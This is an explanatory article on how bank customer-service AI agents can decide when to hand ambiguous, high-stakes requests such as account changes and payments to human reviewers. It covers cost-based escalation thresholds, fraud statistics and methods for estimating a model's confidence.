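# Training customer-facing AI agents to hand ambiguous, high-stakes requests to human specialists at the right rate

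## What it means for an AI agent to hand a case to a person

In customer service, escalation means passing a case from whoever first received it to someone with more authority or expertise. At many companies, an AI agent now receives cases first. The agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that talks with customers and can also operate the company's systems. When it escalates a case, it takes no action itself and instead passes the case to a human specialist, called the reviewer, who decides it. The agent's escalation rate is the share of all cases it passes on. This rate matters most in work such as banking and account security, where a wrong action can empty an account and an unnecessary escalation leaves an honest customer waiting.

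Banks already run agents of this kind. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta and Tang, 2026) reports on five in production at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, for work that includes card delivery, debt management and credit limits. Ryt Bank in Malaysia lets its agent move money. A customer types "Transfer RM10 to Mike" or uploads a photograph of a bill, and the agent prepares the payment for the customer to approve (Chua, Tan and colleagues, *Banking Done Right*, 2025). The British bank NatWest has built an agent for customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments. It questions the customer, classifies the case and routes it to the right specialist team (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, *Helping Customers in Distress*, 2026).

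### From the tool call to the reviewer's screen

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers let it do more by giving it tools, which are named functions in the company's software. The model writes a function's name and inputs, and the software runs it. In AWS's *Use agentic self-service*, a guide to Amazon's contact-centre product, the typical tools look up an order, process a refund or update a record. Transferring to a person is another tool on that list. An airline agent in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) has `transfer_to_human_agents` next to `book_reservation` and `cancel_reservation`, so the model escalates a case the same way it cancels a flight, by calling a function.

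After the agent calls a tool to hand off the case, ordinary contact-centre software handles the transfer. In an example from AWS, the agent calls a tool named Escalate and fills in a reason from a fixed list, a summary of at most 500 characters, and the customer's intent and mood. The AI conversation then ends. A scripted flow reads the tool's name and inputs, chooses a queue and transfers the customer to it. The company can set the flow to show the summary to the person who picks up. Google Cloud uses a single tool, `end_session`, to close every conversation, and the agent sets a flag to "true" if a human should take over.

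Next, a router has to find someone to take the case. Twilio's *Lifecycle of a Task* describes how that company's product does this. The router checks the case against a list of filters in order, and the first match determines the queue. It then looks in that queue for an available worker with room for another call or chat. In Twilio's example, a support case waits 15 seconds for one of two preferred workers before the router widens the search to everyone in the queue. If a worker declines the case or doesn't respond in time, the router tries another. Routing doesn't add reviewers, and Google Cloud's *Virtual agent to human agent transfers* provides for "deflections", which send callers elsewhere after hours or when a queue is over capacity.

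Some systems use fixed rules, rather than the model, to make the final decision on a handoff. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a service system that proposes a handoff based on signals from the conversation, then approves or rejects it using rules that track earlier clarifications and requests for a human. More commonly, developers write the conditions for a handoff into the model's instructions in plain English and rely on the model to apply them.

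### A change of email address and a $2,000 payment

Suppose a customer opens a chat with a bank's agent and asks it to change the email address on the account. The customer then asks it to send $2,000 to a payee whom the account has never paid before. The agent has tools for both jobs. It also has several alternatives to using them, and escalation is only one:

- **Act.** The agent changes the address and sends the money.
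- **Ask a question.** Ryt Bank's agent does this when a recipient or an amount is missing. A question can settle what the customer wants. It does less to settle who the customer is, since a thief can answer too.
- **Demand further proof of identity.** Banks call this step-up authentication. Malaysian rules require a second factor, such as a fingerprint or password, once a transfer to another person or the day's total passes 250 ringgit.
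- **Hold the action.** The payment waits while the bank checks, for instance by contacting the customer at the *old* address.
- **Refuse.** The request ends there, and nobody else considers it.
- **Escalate.** A reviewer takes the case and decides.

Some of these work well together. An agent can hold the payment and escalate, so the money doesn't move while the case waits in a queue. The US Federal Reserve's guidance, *Considerations for Financial Institutions to Prevent and Detect Account Takeover Fraud*, similarly proposes combining a temporary hold on suspicious transfers with an alert to the fraud team and contact with the customer.

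The case is ambiguous because honest customers and thieves send the same words. People do change email providers and pay new landlords or builders. But the two requests together also fit account takeover, which the Federal Reserve's *Account Takeover Fraud Mitigation Toolkit* defines as a criminal gaining unauthorised access to a legitimate account and exploiting it. Changing the email address locks out the owner and makes it harder for the bank to warn them. The Federal Reserve's *Account Takeover Fraud* detection guide describes a similar case in which each signal may look harmless by itself: a criminal logs in with stolen credentials, updates the contact details, switches off alerts, and then calls the contact centre to request a large wire transfer.

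The amount is little help in spotting a thief either. In one of the Federal Reserve's worked examples, a rule flags transfers above $10,000, so it would not flag a transfer of $2,000. Thieves study an account's history and keep to its usual amounts and timing, according to the Federal Reserve's *Understanding Account Takeover Fraud*. The bank can look beyond the chat and check whether the device is familiar or the location typical. These checks help, but they cannot settle every case because honest customers buy new phones and travel.

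An identity check does not remove the doubt either. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests service agents in a simulated bank whose rules accept any two of date of birth, email, phone number and address. A thief who has bought or phished those details will pass. One-time codes are stronger, but criminals posing as bank staff talk account owners into reading them out, as the FBI warned in *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025). Transferring the case to a person does not guarantee a correct decision, because staff can be deceived too. US bank regulators note in the FFIEC's *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* that attackers have frequently tricked call-centre employees into resetting passwords.

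The case is high-stakes mainly because a payment is hard to undo. The FBI received more than 5,100 complaints of account takeover between January and November 2025, with losses above $262 million, or roughly $51,000 per complaint. Thieves quickly wire the money to accounts they control, many linked to cryptocurrency wallets, where it is hard to trace and recover. The FFIEC guidance lists irrevocability as one sign of a high-risk transaction, along with the amount and the likelihood and impact of fraud.

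Published instructions for agents differ on what to do with such a customer. Twilio's *Escalate to a human agent* offers sample instructions that send a conversation to a person whenever it involves "billing disputes or account security". Read literally, they would escalate every change of email address. Under the general rules of the simulated bank in Shi and colleagues, the agent may change account settings once the customer has passed the two-detail check, and it should transfer a case only if it "absolutely" has to. The sample triggers from AWS concern failed tools, frustrated customers and requests that need special expertise or coordination, so a thief who is polite and makes a simple request might not set off any of them. These are templates and test rules that a real bank would adapt, but none of them tells the agent to weigh the chance that this customer is a thief against the time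 a reviewer would spend on the case.

### Two meanings of "well-calibrated"

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) describes this weighing. The agent makes a prediction, such as "this request is genuine", and estimates the probability that the prediction is correct, which is the model's confidence. It then compares the expected cost of acting with the cost of escalating, and hands the case over when acting would cost more. This comparison determines the escalation threshold, the estimated probability of error above which the agent escalates.

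People who call an agent "well-calibrated" may mean either half of this procedure. Statisticians mean that its probability estimates match observed frequencies, so that about 2% of the requests it gives a 2% chance of error turn out to be errors. Managers of a service operation more often mean that its escalation rate, the share of cases it hands over, is about what the costs justify.

An agent can estimate probabilities well without having a suitable threshold for acting on them. It might correctly put the risk in the running case at 3%, but if its instructions tell it to act unless fraud is more likely than not, it will still let most thieves through. Other agents have a threshold that suits the costs but apply it to bad estimates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that the two abilities were largely independent across the eight language models they tested. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, escalated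 very readily even though it behaved as if it were right 97% of the time, while the models' actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

### The right number of cases, and the wrong ones

An agent can look good in both senses and still be useless, as an invented example shows. A bank receives 10,000 requests like the running case, and 100 of them come from thieves, so the base rate of fraud (its frequency before anyone examines a particular case) is 1%. Suppose the costs justify escalating 500 requests, and two agents each escalate that many. Agent A picks the requests that look riskiest, while Agent B picks at random.

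| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests escalated | 500 | 500 |
| Thieves among them | 80 | 5 |
| Thieves let through (false negatives) | 20 | 95 |
| Honest customers escalated (false positives) | 420 | 495 |

When an agent escalates suspected fraud, a false positive is an honest customer's request that it escalates, and a false negative is a thief's request that it doesn't. Both agents escalate 5% of requests, so a manager who watches only the rate will see no difference. Agent B can even be well calibrated. If it gives every request a 1% chance of fraud, its estimates match the actual frequency, because 1% of requests are fraudulent. But B lacks discrimination, the ability to give thieves a higher estimate than honest customers. Applying a threshold to B's identical estimates would escalate everyone or no one, so B has to choose requests at random to reach 5%. A sound escalation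 rate has to come from applying the threshold to estimates that differ from case to case.

Averages can hide a similar fault in real models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from GPT-5-mini's escalations that its estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%. But the estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low for some loan applications and up to 27 points too high for some judgements about toxic comments. Although these errors nearly cancel in the average, they would lead the model to hand over loan decisions that it gets right and act on comment decisions that it gets wrong.

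Because the base rate of theft is low, 420 of the 500 requests that Agent A escalates (84%) come from honest customers, even though A is a good detector. Those escalations are not necessarily mistakes, since a request with a one-in-six chance of being theft may well deserve a reviewer's attention, and the customer's honesty becomes clear only afterwards. Over-escalation means sending a reviewer a case that the agent should have handled, and under-escalation means acting on a case that it should have sent to a reviewer, both judged by what the agent could know at the time. False positives and false negatives, by contrast, are defined by how a case turned out, and even a well-run system will produce some of both.

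Atreya and colleagues report precision and recall above 90% for handoffs by NatWest's agent. Precision is the share of handoffs that were warranted, and recall is the share of warranted handoffs that the agent made. By comparison, Agent A has a recall of 80% and a precision of only 16%. But the NatWest handoffs cover situations that are evident from the customer's words, such as a wish to end the chat or signs of vulnerability, and the bank tested them with a set of trigger phrases. The thief in the running case uses no such phrase, so a bank cannot use the NatWest figures to estimate how often its agent would catch a thief like this.

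The table also shows the three harms that an escalation policy has to balance. The thieves let through are missed fraud. The honest customers who are escalated face customer friction, which means delays, extra checks and wrongful refusals. Escalation is not the only source of friction. Chua and colleagues cite research that places repeated authentication steps among the most common usability complaints in digital banking. All 500 cases go to the reviewers, whose capacity is the number of cases they can examine properly in a given period. Exceeding that capacity causes reviewer overload, in which cases wait longer or are reviewed more hastily. If the bank lowers the threshold to try to catch A's remaining 20 thieves, it will stop more honest customers and lengthen the queue. Better estimates of which requests are risky could reduce all three harms at once.

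## When handing a case over costs less than acting

A bank can weigh missed fraud against customers' delays and reviewers' time only if it expresses all three in one unit, usually money. Once each outcome has a price, the bank can derive the escalation threshold with a few lines of algebra. The same algebra shows which prices matter most and how much a badly calibrated agent costs.

### Chow's rule

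*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* traces the method to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied pattern-recognition systems that could "reject" a doubtful input instead of labelling it. In the simplest version, a correct label costs nothing, a wrong label costs 1, and a rejection costs a fixed amount *c*. If the system's best guess has probability *p* of being right, giving that label has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Rejecting therefore has the lower expected cost when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is below 1 − *c*.

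DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju apply this rule to agents. They write c_w for the cost of a wrong action and c_l for the cost of the human labour that an escalation uses. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_w, so the agent should escalate when *p* is below 1 − c_l/c_w. Their first theorem states that, for a calibrated agent, this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. With a lower one, the agent acts on some cases whose expected loss exceeds the price of a review. With a higher one, it pays for reviews that cost more than the losses they could prevent. (Strictly, a slightly wrong threshold does no harm if no cases fall in the gap.)

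Suppose a fraud in the running case costs the full $2,000 and a review costs $8. The threshold is then 1 − 8/2,000, or 99.6%, so the agent should escalate unless it is at least 99.6% sure that the request is genuine.

### Reviewers who err and customers who wait

That figure is too low because it leaves out reviewers' mistakes and the cost of delay to honest customers. Suppose a delay costs an honest customer $12 and reviewers miss 10% of the frauds they examine. Let *q* be the probability that the request is fraudulent.

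- **Acting** costs 2,000*q*.
- **Escalating** costs 8 + 12(1 − *q*) + 200*q*. The bank always pays for the review. An honest customer also bears the delay, and a thief still gets away with the $2,000 one time in ten.

The second expression simplifies to 20 + 188*q*. The two costs are equal when 1,812*q* = 20, which gives a threshold of about 1.1%. In general, with review cost *r*, delay cost *d*, loss *L* and a share *m* of frauds that reviewers miss, the threshold is:

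q* = (r + d) / (L(1 − m) + d)

The customer's wait alone raises the threshold from 0.4% to 1.0%. Reviewers' misses add another 0.1 percentage points, and even if reviewers missed half of all frauds, the threshold would be only 2.0%.

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of rejecting honest people, which can matter more. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) simulated fraud analysts who make both errors when reviewing bank account applications. In one scenario, the analysts missed about 17% of the frauds and rejected about 28% of the honest applicants. The paper priced each wrongful rejection at 0.057 of a missed fraud, or $114 on a $2,000 loss. Using those numbers in the running case raises the threshold to about 3%. The simulated error rates can't be assumed to hold for any real team, but they show that a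 bank has to measure both kinds of error before it can trust a threshold.

Above a second, higher threshold, the agent might refuse without involving a reviewer. If wrongly refusing an honest customer costs $500, refusing becomes cheaper than escalating once the probability of fraud passes about 70%. On cost alone, the agent would therefore act when that probability is below 1.1%, escalate when it is between 1.1% and 70%, and refuse when it is higher.

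### Why most escalated customers are honest

At the 1.1% threshold, an escalated request is about 90 times as likely to come from an honest customer as from a thief. The review is still worth its cost, because preventing one $2,000 loss pays for many $20 interruptions. Long runs of cleared cases are therefore expected, though a manager who sees reviewers clear dozens in a row may conclude that the agent escalates too often.

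The two agents from the previous section each escalated 500 of 10,000 requests. To show what those escalations achieved, the table compares the cost of each agent's results with the cost of never escalating.

| | Never escalate | Agent A (riskiest requests) | Agent B (random requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Delays to honest customers | $0 | $5,040 | $5,940 |
| Fraud that reviewers miss | $0 | $16,000 | $1,000 |
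| Fraud that the agent lets through | $200,000 | $40,000 | $190,000 |
| **Total** | **$200,000** | **$65,040** | **$200,940** |

Agent A saves the bank about $135,000, although 84% of the people it stops are honest. Agent B does slightly worse than an agent that never escalates. Each request it escalates has a 1% chance of fraud, just under the break-even threshold, so the average review costs a little more than it saves.

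### The price of a wrong estimate

These savings depend on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. Suppose it estimates the risk of fraud at 0.5% when the true risk is 2%. It calculates an expected cost of $10 for acting and about $21 for escalating, so it acts. The true expected costs are $40 for acting and $23.76 for escalating, so each such mistake costs the bank an average of $16.24.

The reverse error, overestimating the chance of fraud, costs less. If the true chance is 0.5% and the agent estimates 2%, it escalates at a cost of $20.94 when acting would have cost $10. A needless escalation wastes at most $20, the cost of the review and the delay, whereas acting on a certain fraud wastes $1,792. But honest customers far outnumber thieves, so needless escalations can still cost more in total.

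DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove in their second theorem that a constant bias in the agent's estimates has the same effect as moving its threshold by that amount, and that expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction. With a threshold near 1%, even a small bias does damage. An agent that always puts the risk 1.5 percentage points too low will act on every request with a true risk up to 2.6%. If it puts the risk 1.2 points too high, it will escalate every request, including those with no risk. On other tasks, the same researchers measured errors in language models that reached tens of percentage points.

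A bank that knows the bias and knows it is constant can cancel it by moving the threshold in the opposite direction. Errors that differ between kinds of case are harder to fix. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A bank could tune one threshold for approvals and another for refusals.

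However, the agent's risk estimates only need to be accurate near the threshold for escalating. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the cost of rejecting is 0.2, once an answer is known to be more than 80% likely to be right, it doesn't matter whether the probability is 88% or 96%. Similarly, the bank's agent should escalate whether the risk of fraud is 20% or 60%, but it must be able to tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk because that difference determines whether it should escalate.

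### Sums, reversibility and cheaper checks

No single threshold suits every request. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a form of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection varies from case to case. For a bank, the cost of an error varies too. If the other prices stay as they are, the threshold falls steeply as the sum at stake grows:

| Sum at stake | Escalate when the risk of fraud exceeds |
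|---|---|
| $50 | 35% |
| $200 | 10% |
| $2,000 | 1.1% |
| $20,000 | 0.11% |

Below about $9, a review costs more than it could ever save.

Reversibility affects the threshold through the same term, because only money that nobody can get back counts as a loss. If the bank could recall four-fifths of a stolen payment, the loss would shrink to $400 and the threshold would rise to 5.4%. Reimbursing the victim moves the loss to the bank without reducing it. The email change in the running case looks simple to undo, but its real cost is the theft it makes easier. An agent that treats the change only as a correction to a contact record will set its threshold far too high.

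A check often costs less overall than a review. Suppose an identity check costs $1, stops 60% of thieves and lets every honest customer through. At a 2% risk of fraud, checking and then acting costs $17, against $23.76 for a review and $40 for acting at once. The check is worth its cost because it lowers the estimated risk for a customer who passes to 0.8%, which is under the threshold. With these numbers, the agent should act at once below a risk of 0.08%. Between 0.08% and about 2.7%, it should check, and act if the customer passes. Above 2.7%, it should send even customers who pass to a reviewer, because too much risk remains.

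The 60% is the least reliable figure in this calculation, because thieves can talk customers into giving up their one-time codes. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) finds that strong authentication still works against the frauds it was designed for, but that manipulation of the payer is growing. An identity check doesn't stop a scam that has deceived the real account owner, because the owner can pass it honestly.

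A clarifying question takes less time than a handoff, but it is worth asking only if some answer would change what the agent does. If a customer has two saved payees called Mike, asking which one to pay resolves the ambiguity in a few seconds. Asking what the $2,000 is for may not help, because a thief could also answer "rent".

### Testing the prices against fraud statistics

The $2,000 loss is realistic for account takeover. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the British banks' trade body, puts 2025 losses at £104.4 million for remote banking fraud, in which a criminal gets into someone's account and transfers money out. That is about £2,800 for each of the 37,646 cases, with averages of roughly £1,700 in mobile banking and £5,500 in internet banking. Takeovers of card accounts cost much less, about £460 per case, and the FBI complaints described earlier averaged far more. All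 the British figures include money that banks later recovered.

Other defences could reduce the loss from the agent's mistakes. UK Finance reports that banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal through remote banking. If later controls caught the same share of the fraud the agent let through, the expected loss on a $2,000 fraud would be $600 and the threshold would rise to 3.6%. A bank that ignores those controls when setting its threshold will send reviewers cases that another system would have stopped.

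The answer also depends on whose losses the bank counts. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in the European Economic Area in 2024, mainly because of scams that tricked them into paying, according to FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024*. In Britain, victims recovered 88% of the money they lost to scams covered by the Payment Systems Regulator's reimbursement rules over 18 months (PSR, 2026). A bank that counted only its own 15% share of a $2,000 loss would set its threshold at 7.1% instead of 1.1%, and would let through many payments that cost its customers more than a review would have cost the bank.

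The fraud rate for ordinary payments is well below any of these thresholds. In *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor*, Delesalle and Davey (2026) calculate that about 1 in 2,500 UK payments was fraudulent in 2025. Among payments made through open banking, in which another company's app starts a transfer from the customer's account, the rate was about 1 in 6,000. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) puts the Irish rate at about 1 in 10,000. If the starting rate is 1 in 2,500, the new email address and the new payee would together have to make fraud about 28 times as likely before a review saved more than it cost. They may well do so, but a bank would have to establish that from its own records.

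The $8 review cost and the $12 delay cost are harder to test. Eight dollars covers 12 minutes of a specialist's time at $40 an hour, and a half-hour investigation would raise the threshold to 1.8%. The best source on delays is Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which assessed British rules on authorised push payment (APP) scams, where criminals trick people into sending money themselves. Banks and payment firms told the evaluators that they had added warnings, questions, holds and freezes, but they supplied no comparable data on false positives or on how many legitimate payments they had delayed.

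That evaluation suggests that friction can drive customers away. After one firm began asking customers to use a card reader for their first open banking payment to a merchant, the share of payments that customers completed fell by about 10 percentage points. If one delayed customer in ten gave up on business worth $120 to the bank, the average delay would cost $12. For a company that misses its payroll, the figure could be $500, which would raise the threshold to 22%. The delay cost is the least certain price in the example and one of the most influential.

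### Costs that resist a price

Some harms have no obvious price. In a survey that Frontier Economics analysed, only 15% of scam victims reported no long-term effect. Nearly half trusted other people less, and 21% felt depressed or anxious. Reimbursement doesn't undo this, so counting only the money lost understates the harm of missed fraud. Delays can also do serious harm. A consumer organisation described a customer with very limited mobility who relied on online banking and had her account frozen. Yet a bank can't assume that every delay reduces trust, because some customers who first complained about an intervention later decided that the bank had been looking after them.

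Vulnerability is hard to weigh partly because firms disagree about who is vulnerable. Frontier Economics found that the share of scam claims in which firms judged the customer vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38%. An agent that used these labels to lower its threshold for handing cases over would treat the same person differently at different banks.

Minimising cost can also concentrate delays on particular groups. One payment firm told the evaluators that it focused its checks on customers who were "not very tech savvy, the elderly with a lot of balance". These customers may face more fraud and have more to lose, which is a reason to check them more, but the honest majority among them then wait more often than everyone else. Biased risk estimates make this worse. If the agent overstates the risk for one group by a single percentage point, it will escalate every member whose true risk exceeds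 0.1%, while it escalates other customers only above 1.1%. A bank can limit this by capping how often it delays honest customers in each group and minimising cost within those caps.

### Rules that override the threshold

A bank may reasonably skip the calculation in some cases and always provide a person, most clearly when the customer asks for one. The customer may know that the agent has misunderstood, which is the kind of error that won't show up in the agent's estimate. Thieves can ask for a person too, so the bank should guarantee a conversation with a reviewer but leave the payment on hold.

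Broad escalation rules are expensive, though. If a bank escalated every $2,000 payment when only 1 in 2,500 was fraudulent, each review would cost about $19 more on average than letting the agent act.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as adopted in 2016, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still automate these decisions if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

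Article 22 is narrower than a general right to speak to a human. A genuine customer has nothing to contest when the agent approves their payment, so Article 22 matters mostly at the upper threshold, where the agent would refuse a payment or freeze an account by itself. Freezing someone's main account probably counts as a significant effect, while refusing one payment is more debatable. A token human reviewer may not be enough, because in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily.

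The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR may change. The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (June 2026) proposes amending fourteen articles of the regulation, so a bank needs to check the text in force before it writes Article 22 into an agent's rules. A 2023 EU directive on financial services sold at a distance covers chatbots more directly. Under it, a consumer using a firm's online tools can ask for a person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards.

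The law also limits when a bank can hold a payment for review. British regulations from 2024 let a bank delay an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order, but only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and needs the time to contact the customer or someone else. A 1.1% risk justifies an $8 review on cost, but it probably does not amount to reasonable grounds for suspicion. The reviewer may therefore have to decide cases near that threshold within the normal time for making the payment.

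## Estimating the chance that the agent is wrong

In the running case, the agent can go wrong in two ways. It can misread the request or misuse its tools, for instance by paying the wrong Mike. It can also correctly carry out a request from a thief. Most signals from the language model itself concern the first kind of error. "Send $2,000 to this new payee" is a clear instruction, so the model's high confidence about its meaning can be justified even when a thief typed it.

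Researchers usually evaluate a signal by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures discrimination but not calibration. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that when a test pools easy and hard tasks, a signal can score well just by giving the easy tasks higher confidence. A bank's agent could get a high AUROC by being more confident about balance enquiries than about transfers, even if its confidence didn't distinguish the transfers it would handle correctly from those it would get wrong.

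### Signals from the language model

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a tool call gives the probability of the whole call. This product shrinks as calls get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 have a product of 0.32 and a geometric mean of 0.69. Researchers can also use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidate tokens at each position.

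These numbers require no extra computation, but many commercial providers don't release them. They also mix doubt about wording with doubt about meaning, since the model may split probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" although they are the same answer. A conversation also requires a way to combine the numbers from different turns. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested this on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. For one model on the telecoms tasks, averaging over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73. Using only the first turn gave 0.23, so failures usually received higher confidence than successes.

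The simplest alternative is to ask the model how sure it is. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) compares asking for a single number, for two candidate answers with a probability each, and for a full set of probabilities that sum to 1. With a single number, the model can focus on the answer it already rates highest. A related method is to show the model its own work and read off the probability it assigns to the token "True". Words are a poor substitute for numbers. For GPT-4o, an older model, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists a mean probability of 0.71 for "I think" and 0.68 for "almost certain".

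How far to trust a stated number depends on the model and the task:

- On questions that required searching for evidence, GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the cleaner questions, according to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026).
- When models had to name the author of a text, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and 5% accuracy. The Claude models understated their confidence. Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers were wrong at a stated confidence of 80% or more, as *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports.
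- GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed its own software fixes and predicted that 73% would work, but 35% did, as Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found.
- On the task of spotting which answer a seventeen-year-old wrote, stated confidence was useless or pointed the wrong way for five of six models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) warns that sending the low-confidence answers to human reviewers would, for three of those models, send the wrong ones.

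A model's probability estimates can be far too high and still rank cases usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it thought it could probably settle. Its probabilities were much too high, but more often than not it gave higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to resolve than to those it didn't.

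*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) found that an agent's stated confidence separates successes from failures well when the transcript shows that something went wrong, but much less well when the failure is silent. Fraud is a silent failure because the transfer goes through, the software reports success, and the transcript looks just like an honest customer's. In long research tasks, *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured an average AUROC of 0.85 for confidence stated at the very end, but with a payment, the money would already be gone by then.

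Agreement among repeated samples is a third signal. The developer runs the model several times with some randomness and counts how often it does the same thing. If seven runs in ten pay the same Mike, the confidence is 70%. For written answers, a refinement called semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning. Actions are harder to group, because two different database queries can return the same record. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore tried several comparisons, using three extra runs per task and five models, most of them small:

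| Signal | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 |
| The model assesses its own transcript | One model call | 0.69 |
| Runs use the same tools | Three full runs | 0.71 |
| Runs end with a compatible message | Three full runs and a text comparison | 0.60 |
| A second model judges that runs reached the same outcome | Three full runs and three model calls | 0.69 |

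These averages use the best version of each signal for each model and task, chosen with hindsight, so a company that had to choose in advance would do worse. The extra runs also took place in a simulator. A live agent can resample only its next action, because it can't send the $2,000 four times to see whether it always does so. When Bouchard and Chauhan tried resampling only the next action on the airline tasks, the AUROC was at most 0.59. Sampling is also too coarse for fraud, since ten samples can give a risk estimate of 10% or 20% but not 1%, and all ten may agree if a thief's story is convincing.

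*TRACER* (2026) combines signals from the agent's and the customer's turns into one risk score for the conversation. It reports that this score predicted failures better than every simpler signal it tried on the same family of customer-service tests.

The last internal signal comes from a probe, a small classifier (often a logistic regression) that uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, to predict whether its output is right. A probe takes little compute to run but needs access to the model's internals and labelled outcomes. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on three open models doing office, banking and travel tasks. On ordinary runs, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.70, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for the entropy of the tool-call tokens.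 Under one type of attack, the AUROC of the largest model's probe fell to 0.43, while the AUROC for entropy stayed at 0.76.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that probes did better on factual questions. It also found that training a model to answer more accurately often made its token probabilities and self-assessments weaker signals of error. A probe held up much better, provided the researchers refitted it to the newly trained model. A bank that updates its agent's model therefore has to retest the confidence signal, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes.

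### A fraud score and a second opinion

A bank can estimate whether the customer is a thief by training a risk classifier on past transactions labelled fraudulent or legitimate. The classifier scores each new transaction using evidence such as the device and the payee's history, and the agent can fetch that score with a tool.

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, built such a classifier on PaySim, a synthetic set of 6.4 million mobile-money transactions, of which 0.13% are fraudulent. The first version had an average precision of 0.998 (a measure of how well the ranking puts fraud at the top, where 1 is the maximum). However, it could identify fraud from the simulator's balance fields, which added up almost exactly for fraudulent transactions but not for most legitimate ones. Without those fields, average precision fell to 0.77.

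A classifier's score is not necessarily a probability. Because fraud was so rare, Sharma made each fraudulent example count about 774 times as much as a legitimate one during training. This common practice inflates the scores. Dividing the odds by 774 turns a score of 0.5 into a risk of about 0.13%. The test results fit that correction. Of the 103,165 transactions that scored between 0.2 and 0.8, only 184, or 0.18%, were fraudulent. An agent that read 0.5 as an even chance of fraud would overestimate the risk by a factor of several hundred. At the prices in the running case, the average transaction in this apparently uncertain band would not be worth reviewing.

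Sharma then tested whether a language-model agent could improve on the classifier in doubtful cases. The sample contained 60 cases that the classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent. The agent used Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. It could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and the reasons for it, the accounts' connections, and the most similar past cases. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate".

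The agent got 39 cases right, while a rule that called a case fraudulent whenever the classifier's score was at least 0.5 got 43 right. They disagreed on eight cases, of which the agent got two right. In all eight, the score was at least 0.5, but the agent cleared the transaction because it resembled a legitimate past case more closely than a fraudulent one. The agent's written reasons were coherent even when it was wrong, so a reviewer who judged it by its explanations would have trusted it too much.

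The agent never chose to escalate. After seeing these results, Sharma devised a rule that escalated a case when the agent disagreed with the classifier and the classifier's score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule escalated two of the 60 cases, and the agent was wrong on both. The agent was right on 39 of the remaining 58, or 67.2%, compared with 65% of all 60. This small gain was measured on the same cases Sharma had used to devise the rule, and the result is still below the 71.7% that the classifier alone achieved on all 60.

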